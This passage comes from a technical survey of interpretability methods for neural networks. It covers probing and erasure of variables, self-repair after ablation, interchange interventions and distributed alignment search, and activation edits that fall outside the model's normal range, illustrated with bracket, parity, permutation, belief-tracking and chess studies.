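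Both studies deleted depth just before the output, and the difference between their tasks is enough to explain the opposite results. In strictly nested strings, changing the depth from 4 to 5 doesn't change the correct closing bracket if the last unclosed bracket stays the same. A model that used depth for other purposes would therefore show no drop in long-distance accuracy when depth was deleted. In Singh's strings, however, changing a depth from 1 to 0 makes a closing bracket illegal.

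### Subject–verb agreement and other solutions

Sharma and colleagues repeated part of their study with sentences built from a template. Each sentence had one subject, up to three prepositional phrases containing distracting nouns, and a final marker where the model had to supply a verb that agreed with the subject. In "the keys near the cabinet", the verb must agree with "keys". A model of the same size got 99.2 to 99.4 per cent of verbs right, however many distracting nouns there were.

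In three of four training runs, blocking the second layer's link from the final marker to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the first layer carried part of the information, and the model failed only when the researchers blocked the link in both layers. Patching again located the retrieval in the second layer's attention.

The researchers say that their other finding, that a variable can be decodable but unnecessary, also carries over, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their example is the number of distracting nouns, which a probe could read on familiar sentences but not on unfamiliar ones. Correct agreement does not require this variable, but they did not report deleting it. The model does need the subject's number, which probes read with at least 99 per cent accuracy.

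One of the bracket models also differed from the others, using the first layer's attention to find the opener. Wen, Li, Liu and Risteski (*Transformers are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, 2023) had found that transformers can solve bracket tasks in many ways, often without attention patterns that resemble a stack. The link that Sharma and colleagues blocked is therefore essential in most of their models, but another model with the same accuracy may not have it.

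All their models have two layers with one attention head each, and every answer depends on retrieving a single earlier token. The researchers note that such tasks may favour a single strong attention link, and that the gap between what can be decoded and what the model uses could be smaller where a model has to combine several variables. Othello requires a model to do this.

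## Parity and permutation models: deleting a direction without deleting the information

Sharma and colleagues deleted the directions that carried depth in their bracket models, and the models still chose the right closing brackets. Concluding from such a result that a model does not need a variable requires assuming that the deletion removed the variable. Jiang tested this assumption in small models that track a running state and found that it usually fails.

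### Two copies of one fact

Suppose an activation contains a binary variable *y* twice,

*h* = (*y*, *y*),

and a probe happens to read only the first number. Deleting that number leaves *h*′ = (0, *y*). The old probe now gives the same output for every input, but a newly trained probe can read *y* from the second number without error.

If the model's later layers read the first number, the ablation makes its accuracy collapse even though *y* is still in the activation. If they read the second, its answers don't change even though the model depends entirely on *y*. When a variable is encoded redundantly like this, the size of the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model needs the variable. Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting any ablation. If the new probe can still decode the variable, the ablation tested only the model's dependence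 on the deleted direction.

### Refitted probes in small models

Jiang trained four-layer models, with activations of 128 numbers, to compute parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even), bracket depth or the result of a series of permutations. In the permutation task, each token either swaps the first two of three objects or rotates all three, and the model outputs which of the six possible arrangements results. The order of the tokens matters. For example, if a rotation moves the first object to the end, a swap followed by a rotation turns ABC into ACB, while a rotation followed by a swap turns it into CBA. Jiang trained five architectures (a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU) four times on each task, for a total of 60 models.

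On parity, a probe on Mamba's last layer had an accuracy of 0.987. After Jiang deleted the direction that probe used, a new probe reached 0.988. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, both figures were 1.000. In 58 of the 60 models, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Both exceptions were Mamba models trained on parity, and only one of them lost much accuracy. New probes also recovered the accuracy when Jiang deleted all the directions that a probe used, up to five for the six arrangements and ten for the eleven depths.

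Deleting one direction removed neither parity nor bracket depth from the models, so the resulting drop in accuracy is a misleading guide to which of them the models use. The models lost 0 to 4.9 per cent of their advantage over chance on parity and permutations, but about a third on bracket depth, which could be misread as evidence that they use depth and ignore parity. The exact losses are uncertain because an appendix gives much larger ones for parity (19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer), and the paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures.

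Deleting a direction can also remove very little of the activation. Jiang rescales each number in the activation to the same spread before training a probe. Converting the probe's weights back divides each one by the original spread, so numbers that hardly vary receive large weights. As a result, the activations can vary very little along the probe's direction. In the pretrained Mamba on parity, they varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so the 0.02 per cent loss from deleting it is no evidence about use. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the variation along the probe's direction is less than three times that along a random direction.

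### Deleting directions until no probe works

To remove the variable itself, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, an algorithm that Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020. It deletes what a probe reads, trains another probe, and repeats:

1. Train a linear probe with weights *W* to read the variable from the activations.
2. Compute the projection *P* that removes the directions *W* reads, so that *WPh* = 0 for every activation *h*.
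3. Replace each *h* with *Ph* and train a new probe on the result.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

The experimenter then deletes all the collected directions while the model runs, and compares the loss with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. For (*y*, *y*), the first round might delete the first number and the second round the second number, after which no probe can read *y*.

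Elazar and colleagues used this algorithm with BERT to test whether the model uses the information a probe decodes, and they called the test amnesic probing. The rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from erasing that information was only about 0.09.

They also checked whether erasing part of speech had removed the intended information. When they supplied the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the output layer, BERT's accuracy rose from 61.9 to 97.3 per cent, so losing the labels was enough to explain the earlier drop in accuracy. For grammatical dependency, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so erasing it had also removed other information. BERT's new mistakes also fit the loss of part of speech. In one test it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark,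 it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, compared with 200 before the erasure.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that amnesic probing assumes an erasure procedure can remove the target information precisely. Jiang's results show how hard that is. The table gives averages over four runs, with each loss as a percentage of the model's advantage over chance. Jiang stopped after 100 deletions if a probe could still read the variable.

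| Task and model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Model's loss | Loss from random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (chance 50%) | | | | |
| Transformer | 96 | 65.6 | 94.5 | 0.1 |
| Mamba | 72 | 51.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7 | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | 100 | 85.9 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| GRU | 100 | 64.6 | 77.9 | 2.4 |
| Permutations (chance 16.7%) | | | | |
| Transformer | 96 | 19.4 | 96.8 | 3.9 |
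| Mamba | 97 | 22.2 | 97.4 | 1.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4 | 98.1 | 2.1 |
| LSTM | 100 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 0.0 |
| GRU | 100 | 34.9 | 85.3 | 2.8 |

In nine of the ten rows, the models lost 78 to 98 per cent of their advantage, compared with at most 3.9 per cent for random deletions. Deleting single directions had given the opposite impression. But apart from some GRU runs, Jiang made these deletions after the last layer, where the output weights must use the parity or arrangement to report it. The correct verdict was therefore known in advance, which makes the experiment a good check on the two methods, and only deleting many directions gave that verdict.

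A model can suffer a large loss even when the information is still decodable. After the deletion, a new probe still read parity from the LSTM with 85.9 per cent accuracy, yet the model had lost nearly all its advantage. This loss shows that the output weights depend on the deleted directions, just as in the (*y*, *y*) model that reads the first number. Mamba-2 provides the clearest evidence, because the accuracy of both its probes and its answers fell almost to chance.

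One Mamba model was an exception. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe read parity with only 51.4 per cent accuracy, but the model solved the task as well as before. Jiang does not explain how. Parity may have survived in a nonlinear form that became readable after the final normalisation step, which divides an activation by its length. Suppose an odd count gives (1, 1) or (1, −1) equally often, and an even count gives (1, 3) or (1, −3) equally often. Both classes average (1, 0), so logistic regression, the kind of linear probe Jiang used, cannot separate them. After division by length, the first number is 0.71 for odd counts and 0.32 for even ones, so the output weights can separate them.

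Before the erasure, nonlinear probes did at most 0.75 percentage points better than linear ones at the layers of main interest. The linear probes were already above 99 per cent, so this comparison could hardly reveal an extra nonlinear copy. Removing every nonlinear trace remains unsolved. Jiang cites a 2022 finding by Ravfogel and colleagues that blocking one kind of nonlinear probe did not protect against another.

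### Fewer deletions and pretrained models

The number of deletions can differ from the number of copies of a variable. In the (*y*, *y*) example, deleting one number at a time takes two rounds, but deleting the single direction (1, 1) removes both copies. In general, once every class has the same average activation, logistic regression predicts the class no better with the activations than without them. For a binary variable such as parity, deleting the direction that connects the two class averages is therefore enough.

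Mean projection works this way. A related method, LEACE, removes all linear information about the target while changing the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that both methods remove the target information more selectively than iterative nullspace projection, which also makes random changes to the activations.

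A deletion method based on averages still needs to be checked with refitted probes on the test data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied directions that distinguish eleven languages in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They calculated ten directions from each language's average activation on one set of mathematics problems, then deleted them from activations on another set. At the layers they singled out, the original probes' accuracy fell to between 24 and 36 per cent in three models and to 94.6 per cent in the fourth. Refitted probes stayed above 99.7 per cent everywhere. One possible reason is that the language averages differ between the two sets of problems, so equalising them on the first does not equalise them on the second.

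Erasure was also incomplete in the pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned. Probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, even after deleting up to 256 directions from 768-dimensional activations. On parity, Pythia-160M lost 71 per cent of its advantage and Mamba-130M lost 89 per cent, while deleting random directions removed at most 2.4 per cent. Jiang regards the 71 and 89 per cent losses as lower bounds on the effect of full erasure. For bracket depth in Pythia, deleting the probes' directions removed 92 per cent of the advantage, but deleting random directions removed 42 per cent, so much of the damage came from deleting a third of the activation.

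### Applying the check to the bracket models

In Jiang's small depth models, 100 random deletions removed between 31 and 64 per cent of the models' advantage, so 32 deletions allow a fairer comparison. With 32 deletions, the transformer lost 83 per cent of its advantage, compared with 4 per cent when the deletions were random. Mamba and Mamba-2 lost 56 and 67 per cent, compared with 3 per cent or less for random deletions. The results for the LSTM and GRU are weaker, because they lost 28 and 14 per cent even when the deletions were random. Jiang made these deletions before the last layer, so they also affected later layers' computations.

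Jiang trained models to report depth, so they had to compute it. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict the next bracket. The right closing bracket does not depend on depth, so their models might not use depth.

Another of Jiang's experiments shows how much the training target can affect what a probe decodes. Two groups of transformers read the same bracket strings, but one learned to report the type of the most recent unclosed bracket and the other learned to report depth. At the third of four layers, a probe identified that bracket type with 96.1 per cent accuracy in the first group and 54.3 per cent in the second, where chance was 50 per cent. The difference disappeared in models with 1.4 billion parameters when Jiang compared them at the same task accuracy.

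The refitted-probe check nonetheless weakens the null result for depth, because without a new probe we can't tell whether Sharma and colleagues' deletion removed depth from the last activation. To test whether the second layer's attention uses depth, an experimenter could erase depth after the first layer at every position, confirm the erasure with new probes, and check whether the second layer still attends to the opener.

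Such a test is difficult because these models are small. Equalising the averages for eleven depths could require deleting ten directions, and deleting just two random directions from the last activation lowered accuracy.

### When later layers compensate

A network can also keep working because its later layers compensate for the damage. When a disc was edited in Othello-GPT's internal board representation, the next layer restored its original state, probably from information at earlier positions. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes another kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model, where ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer.

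They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's top prediction when every other component keeps its original output. Its total effect is the change in that score when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers recompute. If later layers depended on the replaced layer, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

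Across 1,209 factual prompts, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score in the middle of the network. The size of the direct effect predicted compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 per cent of the variation. Earlier researchers had suspected that compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with backups, but this model was trained without it.

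Some of this compensation happens without a backup taking over. McGrath and colleagues found that some late feed-forward layers lower the score of the top prediction, and lower it less after an ablation. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to the score and a later layer subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net gain of 0.3. If the experimenter removes the attention layer, the later layer no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3.

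In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same behaviour in single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score when the head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They measured this across a million tokens in Pythia-1B and also in other model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

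The final normalisation step contributes to this effect even if no other component changes. Removing a head usually makes the activation shorter, and dividing by a smaller length enlarges all the remaining contributions. If they grow by 2 per cent, a score of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they consider this figure only a rough indication. They also traced part of the repair to a few neurons that normally counteract the head. In Llama-7B, the strongest of these neurons made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined.

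More recent work suggests that undamaged networks already show some of this behaviour. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during normal runs in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern.

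When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer wrote partly in the same direction as the missing vector when they removed the contribution, especially early in the network. They caution that such large changes do not occur in normal use and that the compensation may have a separate cause. Their results also suggest that a variable can be readable at one layer only because the next layer has not yet cancelled it.

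These three studies measured scores and layer outputs, not records of a world state. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers also replace the information a missing layer would have supplied, so their 70 per cent figure does not show how well a model would restore a deleted record of a board or depth.

### Separating a backup from an unused variable

A single deletion cannot distinguish a variable with a backup from one that the model ignores. In the (*y*, *y*) example, a backup component might contribute nothing while the first number is present and read the second when the first is missing. The experimenter can delete both numbers, or delete only the first and freeze the backup, which means holding its output at the value from the intact run:

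| What the model reads | Delete the first number | Delete both | Delete the first, backup frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first number | fails | fails | fails |
| Only the second number | works | fails | works |
| The first, with the second as backup | works | fails | fails |
| Neither | works | works | works |

Deleting both numbers reveals whether the model needs *y*, and freezing the backup reveals whether compensation hid the damage.

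In a real network, deleting every copy of a variable may require erasing it at several layers, because later layers can compute it again. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers while the words remained visible in the input. Probes on later layers scored only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points below their usual accuracy. When they hid the word and removed the information after the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1 per cent accuracy, not far above the 31.8 per cent from always guessing the most common class.

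Erasing at several layers takes a lot of compute, because each erasure changes the activations at later layers and the experimenter has to train new probes on the changed activations. With Jiang's limit of 256 deletions per layer, covering all 12 layers of Pythia-160M could take 3,072 rounds of probe training for each fine-tuned model. The damage from deleting unrelated information also accumulates across layers, so the control needs random deletions of the same size at every layer. If the input determines the world state, attention may also recover the information from earlier positions unless the experimenter erases it there too.

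Freezing later components needs less computation. The experimenter stores their outputs during an intact run and reuses them during the ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation factor in this way, which removes its contribution to the repair. But freezing everything downstream would also hide later components' real use of the ablated information. In McGrath and colleagues' model, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because those layers act through later ones. A board record that Othello-GPT's later layers turn into legal moves could likewise appear unused if those layers were frozen.

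The experimenter therefore has to identify the suspected backups, then freeze only those and let the rest of the network respond. The backups may change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens they examined.

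## Stories, permutations and chess: swapping one state variable between two inputs

An interchange intervention replaces the value a model computed for a variable on one input with the value it computed on another. If the model uses the variable, its answer should follow from the new value and everything else in the first input, so the experimenter can predict the specific answer. Erasure leaves the model without a usable value for the variable, and the experimenter can usually predict only that its answers will get worse.

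### Moving a key from the drawer to the box

Take two short stories, each followed by the question "Which room is the key in?"

- Original: "The key is in the drawer. The drawer is in the kitchen. The box is in the garage."
- Counterfactual: "The key is in the box. The drawer is in the attic. The box is in the cellar."

The correct answers are "kitchen" and "cellar". A network could find them in two steps, first looking up the key's container and then that container's room. Researchers write such a hypothesis as a high-level causal model, a small program whose variables they can set by hand:

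container = place(key)

room = place(container)

A different network could compute the key's room while reading the story, and then not need the container to answer the question. Both networks would answer correctly for every story of this kind, so we can't tell them apart by their accuracy.

A swap can. The experimenter runs the program on the original story but sets the container to "box", its value in the counterfactual. The program now answers "garage". The experimenter then runs the network on the original story and overwrites the part of the activation that supposedly holds the container with the same part from the counterfactual run. The new answer indicates what the swap transferred:

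| What the swap transferred | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | kitchen |
| The container, "box" | garage |
| The room, "cellar" | cellar |

"Garage" does not appear in the counterfactual story, so the swap cannot have copied it from there. The network must have combined the new container with the rooms in the original story.

To test a whole program this way, researchers first choose an alignment, which pairs each variable in the program with a part of the network's activations. If the network and the program give the same answer after every matching swap, the program is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. Agreement is rarely perfect, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two answers match. Here are five invented pairs of stories:

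| Original answer | Counterfactual answer | Program after the swap | Network after the swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | cellar | garage | garage | yes |
| hall | attic | office | office | yes |
| study | porch | bedroom | study | no |
| shed | loft | pantry | loft | no |
| cellar | hall | kitchen | kitchen | yes |

Three of the five answers match, so the accuracy is 60 per cent. The third pair failed because the swap had no effect, and the fourth failed because the swap transferred the finished answer instead of the container.

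The null baseline depends on the choice of pairs. In this table the swap always changes the program's answer, so a network unaffected by the swap would score zero. If the key were in the same container in both stories for half of the pairs, the same network would score 50 per cent.

### Learning which part of an activation to swap

A network can store a variable as a weighted sum of activations rather than in a particular set of neurons. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the network uses 0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂. The original activation is (2, 1), which gives 2, and the counterfactual one is (1, 3), which gives 3. Replacing only the first number of the original with the counterfactual's gives (1, 1) and a weighted sum of 1.4, a value that neither input had.

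Rotating the axes solves this. The first new coordinate is the weighted sum, and the second is the perpendicular component, −0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂. The original activations become (2, −1) and the counterfactual ones (3, 1). Swapping in the counterfactual's first coordinate gives (3, −1), which rotates back to (2.6, 1.8). This point has the counterfactual's weighted sum, 3, and the original's perpendicular component, −1.

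Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from examples. With *h* as the original activation, *h*′ as the counterfactual one and *R* as the rotation, the swapped activation is

*ĥ* = *R*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Rh* + *DRh*′].

*D* keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and *I* − *D* does the opposite. The experimenter chooses how many coordinates to assign. For each training pair, the program supplies the correct answer after the swap, called the counterfactual label. Gradient descent then adjusts *R* so that the network gives these labels a high probability, while the network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used in training.

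Unlike a probe, which is trained to predict the variable, this method is trained to change the network's behaviour, so its training doesn't favour a direction that is readable but has no effect. However, a rotation can be too restrictive. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that allows any invertible linear map, which can also stretch and skew the axes.

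The earlier example with activation (*v* + *n*, *n*) and score *v* + 2*n* needs this extra freedom because no swap along a single rotated axis can replace *v* without also disturbing *n*. The linear map that subtracts the second number from the first turns the activation into (*v*, *n*). If *v* is 4 and *n* is 1, the activation is (5, 1) and the score is 6. Replacing *v* with 7 and mapping back gives (8, 1) and the correct score of 9.

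### What Carla believes is in the cup

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used swaps to study how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, answers questions about characters' beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other did. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes Bob's bottle contains. It answered 95.2 per cent of such questions correctly, and each swap experiment used 80 examples that it had got right.

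The researchers hypothesised that the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, determines from the question that the answer is the second drink, and only then retrieves the word "coffee". They call this kind of retrieval a lookback. Attention at a later position matches a reference there (the pointer) with a copy of it at an earlier position (the address), and fetches the information stored beside that copy (the payload).

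To test the last step, they wrote counterfactual stories in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new. The answer in one such story is "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activation at the final position, just before the answer, into the original run:

| Layer of the swap | Answer to the original question | What the swap transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | "the first drink" |
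| After 56 | tea | the word "tea" |

When the swap was made in the middle layers, the model consistently named beer, the first drink in the original story, although the counterfactual story did not mention it. When the swap was made past layer 56, the model gave the counterfactual answer in all 80 cases. The model therefore first represents which drink to name, then retrieves the word itself between layers 52 and 56.

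A second experiment tested the activations at the drink words. The counterfactual story contained the same sentences in reverse order, so beer came second instead of first. The researchers replaced the activation at "beer" with the one at "beer" in the counterfactual, and did the same for "coffee". This left the words in place and changed only the information about their order. Making these replacements at layers 33 to 38 switched the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

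The third experiment shows how a swap can miss a variable that the model uses. The researchers swapped the activations at the characters and objects, which hold the original record of who and what came first. This swap alone did not change the answer, because the model copied the altered record to both the drinks and the question. The two copies still matched and led to the same drink as before. When the researchers froze the activations at the drinks, only the question's copy changed, and the answer switched to the other drink for swaps at layers 20 to 34.

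The results were similar when the stories also stated whether one character could see the other's actions. Swapping the activations of that sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the question and answer prompt changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither swap alone changed the answer. Swapping both changed it from layer 10 onwards, as expected if the model was matching a reference in the question with its copy in the sentence at the layers in between.

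Prakash and colleagues ran these swaps on whole activations. In the main experiments they also swapped smaller subspaces, which they found by a simpler method than distributed alignment search. They computed the main directions of variation across 500 activations and learned which ones to include, with a penalty for each one included. For the pointer and the word at the final position, swapping the subspaces worked as well as swapping the whole activations.

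Whole-activation swaps gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers also repeated some of the tests on BigToM, a more varied set of stories by other researchers. The pointer took effect at similar layers in these stories, 33 to 51, but occupied a substantially different subspace. The same step in the computation can therefore use different directions for different kinds of text, so an edit developed on one set of stories may fail on another.

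These results also affect what counts as the world state in such a model, because the swaps revealed references to parts of the story rather than a record such as "the cup contains coffee". The model combines these references when it reads the question. Prakash and colleagues think this is useful because the model processes the story before it receives any questions.

### How a model combines permutations

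Jiang's erasures showed that models need their representation of the objects' final arrangement to report it, but didn't show how models compute that arrangement. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this computation in language models they trained or fine-tuned to combine permutations of three objects (6 possible arrangements) or five (120).

The obvious program updates the arrangement after each token. This suits a recurrent network, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each update depends on the one before. An associative scan takes fewer steps because it can combine neighbouring permutations without knowing the arrangement they will act on. The first step combines pairs, the second combines pairs of pairs, and so on, so 100 permutations take seven steps.

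A swap can distinguish the two programs even when they give the same answers. Let S swap the first two objects and R move the first object to the end. The original sequence S R R S turns ABC into BCA, and the counterfactual sequence R R S R turns it into CBA. If the experimenter swaps the activation at the fourth position, the answer depends on how much of the sequence that activation already represents:

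| Content of the fourth position | Sequence after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth permutation only | S R R R | BAC |
| The third and fourth combined | S R S R | ABC |
| The whole arrangement so far | R R S R | CBA |

A model that uses an associative scan should give these three answers for swaps at successively deeper layers. In a model that updates the arrangement one token at a time, the fourth position never holds the third and fourth permutations without the first two, so no layer should produce ABC.

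Using activation swaps and probes, Li, Guo and Andreas found that their models consistently learned one of two methods. One closely resembles an associative scan. The other first computes the parity of the permutation (whether it equals an even or odd number of exchanges between two objects), then uses a scan to find the exact arrangement.

Parity is easy to compute because the order of the tokens doesn't affect it. S is one exchange and R amounts to two, so only the number of S tokens matters. Knowing the parity rules out half of the arrangements, leaving 3 of 6 or 60 of 120. A model that uses this shortcut doesn't hold the arrangement as a single variable during the computation, and a swap could change the arrangement's parity without transferring the rest of it.

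The two methods differed markedly in robustness, and the researchers could steer a model towards either with an intermediate training task. A probe for the final arrangement could succeed equally well in both kinds of model, so an experimenter has to look at the intermediate variables to tell them apart.

### Attacked squares in chess

Marosi and Antal (2026) applied distributed alignment search to chess in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained transformers with 9.7 and 24 million parameters on human games, keeping every reply to check in the input but never training the models to predict it. The variable they studied was whether the opponent attacks a square next to the king, because a king may not move onto an attacked square.

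They measured the variable's effect by comparing positions where a square *s* was safe with positions where it was attacked:

sensitivity = log *p*(king moves to *s*, safe) − log *p*(king moves to *s*, attacked).

If a model gives the move a probability of 20 per cent when the square is safe and 2 per cent when it is attacked, the sensitivity is log 10, or about 2.3.

The researchers fitted an eight-dimensional subspace at the token where the model predicts the move. They did this at three points in each of eight training runs and chose the layer where swaps worked best on held-out positions. To test how much the models depended on the subspace, they replaced its contents with their average. This removed 50 to 64 per cent of the sensitivity. In the example, the model would still prefer the safe square, but by a factor of 2.3 to 3.2 instead of 10.

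In all 24 cases, the effect was at least five times that of removing random eight-dimensional subspaces. The subspace therefore carries a large part of the variable's influence on king moves. The remaining 36 to 50 per cent must come from elsewhere, perhaps other directions or information that later layers collect from earlier positions. The removal could also do some general damage, since the researchers accepted an increase of up to 0.20 in the models' loss on other positions. An increase of 0.20 lowers the probability of the correct move by about 18 per cent on average.

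Marosi and Antal then trained the models on replies to check while keeping the subspace blocked. These models needed only 2.9 per cent more data to learn the skill than models with a random subspace blocked. A representation can therefore strongly affect a model's current predictions without being important for learning a closely related skill.

### Swapping a whole activation just before a word

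A successful swap is weak evidence if the activation already contains the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, made such swaps in Qwen3.5-4B, a 32-layer language model, while it wrote out its reasoning on puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the layer 20 activation just before the model named one candidate, B, and replaced it with an activation from elsewhere in the same text. The table shows how often the model then named B or a chosen other candidate, C:

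| Source of the new activation | Names C (%) | Names B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Just before a mention of C | 70.0 | 27.7 |
| A random position | 8.6 | 52.4 |
| Just before another mention of B | 0.6 | 98.2 |

The effect depends on which candidate the copied activation precedes. But Han and colleagues point out that the swap's success is largely expected, because the activation just before a name must contain what the later layers need to write that name. The swap would work whether the model was comparing the candidates or only listing them.

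The swap also hardly affected the model's final answer, which changed in 0.5 per cent of runs with a swap and 0.3 per cent of runs without one. This part of the study was exploratory, and the researchers had not decided in advance how large a change would matter, so they do not conclude that the final answer is independent of the swapped activation.

The same objection applies to the belief experiments after layer 56, where the swap carried over the word "tea", but not to the swaps at layers 34 to 52, because a copied answer could not have produced "beer". Experimenters can guard against copied answers by choosing pairs of inputs for which the program's answer after the swap differs from its answers to both inputs.

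### When a flexible map does the work

In distributed alignment search, the learned map can itself be the reason that a swap succeeds. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the network produces a different activation for every input. Each activation then identifies its input.
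2. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore convert the activation into the values that the algorithm's variables would have on that input, even if the network never computes them.
3. After a swap, the inverse map has to convert the new values back into an activation. If every possible answer has suitable activations that make the later layers produce it, the inverse map can select one that gives the algorithm's answer.

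In the key example, the map could identify the original story from its activation, look up the container and room, and replace the container with "box". It could then return an activation that makes the network answer "garage". The network's answer would match the program's after every swap, even though the map, not the network, had found the room.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". An untrained model cannot do this, yet swaps made with nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy.

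The usual reply is that the map must be constrained, like the reading function in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model. A rotation applies the same transformation to every activation, so it can't handle each input separately as the unrestricted map does. A rotation of 512 numbers still has 130,816 adjustable parameters and can overfit, so the test must use new pairs. Prakash and colleagues' method is more restrictive because it can only include or leave out directions computed beforehand. Their whole-activation swaps use no learned map, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

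But a linear map is the right choice only if the network encodes the variable linearly, which is an assumption. In Othello-GPT, for example, a linear map for black and white would fail even though the model uses the board. Nonlinear maps would avoid this failure but bring back the original problem. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and conclude that causal abstraction is informative only when combined with assumptions about how networks encode information.

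As with probes, a practical check is to test whether the same kind of map works equally well on an untrained copy of the network. Even a linear map that passes this check can work because of pathways that stay dormant on real inputs. Grant and colleagues trace this problem to work from 2023.

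## Edited activations that a model never produces on its own

A successful edit or swap is evidence about a model's normal computation only if later layers process the altered activation as they process real ones. An intervention can create an off-distribution activation, one unlike any that the model computes on real inputs. This may activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs, which may happen to produce the answer the experimenter predicted. The experiment then shows that a change at that layer can produce the answer, but not that the model normally produces it that way.

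### Swapping one coordinate within a disc

Grant and colleagues use a geometric argument to show that a swap between two ordinary activations can produce one that never occurs. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and on real inputs they always lie within a disc of radius 5 around zero. Taking the first number from (5, 0) and the second from (0, 5), both on the disc's edge, gives (5, 5), which is outside the disc at a distance of √50, or about 7.07, from the centre. For a disc of radius *r*, a swap can produce a point up to *r*√2 from the centre.

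Not every swap leaves the disc. Combining the first number of (3, 4) with the second of (4, 3) gives (3, 3), which is inside, while the opposite combination, (4, 4), is outside. Grant and colleagues prove that such swaps always stay within a set of activations only if each number can take any of its values regardless of the others. The only convex shapes that meet this condition are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Learning a rotation first, as distributed alignment search does, would not help here, because a disc has the same shape after any rotation.

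### How far common interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues also measured three kinds of intervention in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference edits, such as Karvonen's skill vector for chess, add the difference between the average activations in two conditions. Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions replace an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. The third kind, subspace swaps, used Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

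Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance between a set of natural activations and a set of altered ones. For two sets of equal size, it pairs each natural activation *h*ᵢ with a different altered one, ĥ_π(i), and chooses the pairing π with the smallest average distance:

EMD = min_π (1/*N*) Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ − ĥ_π(i)‖.

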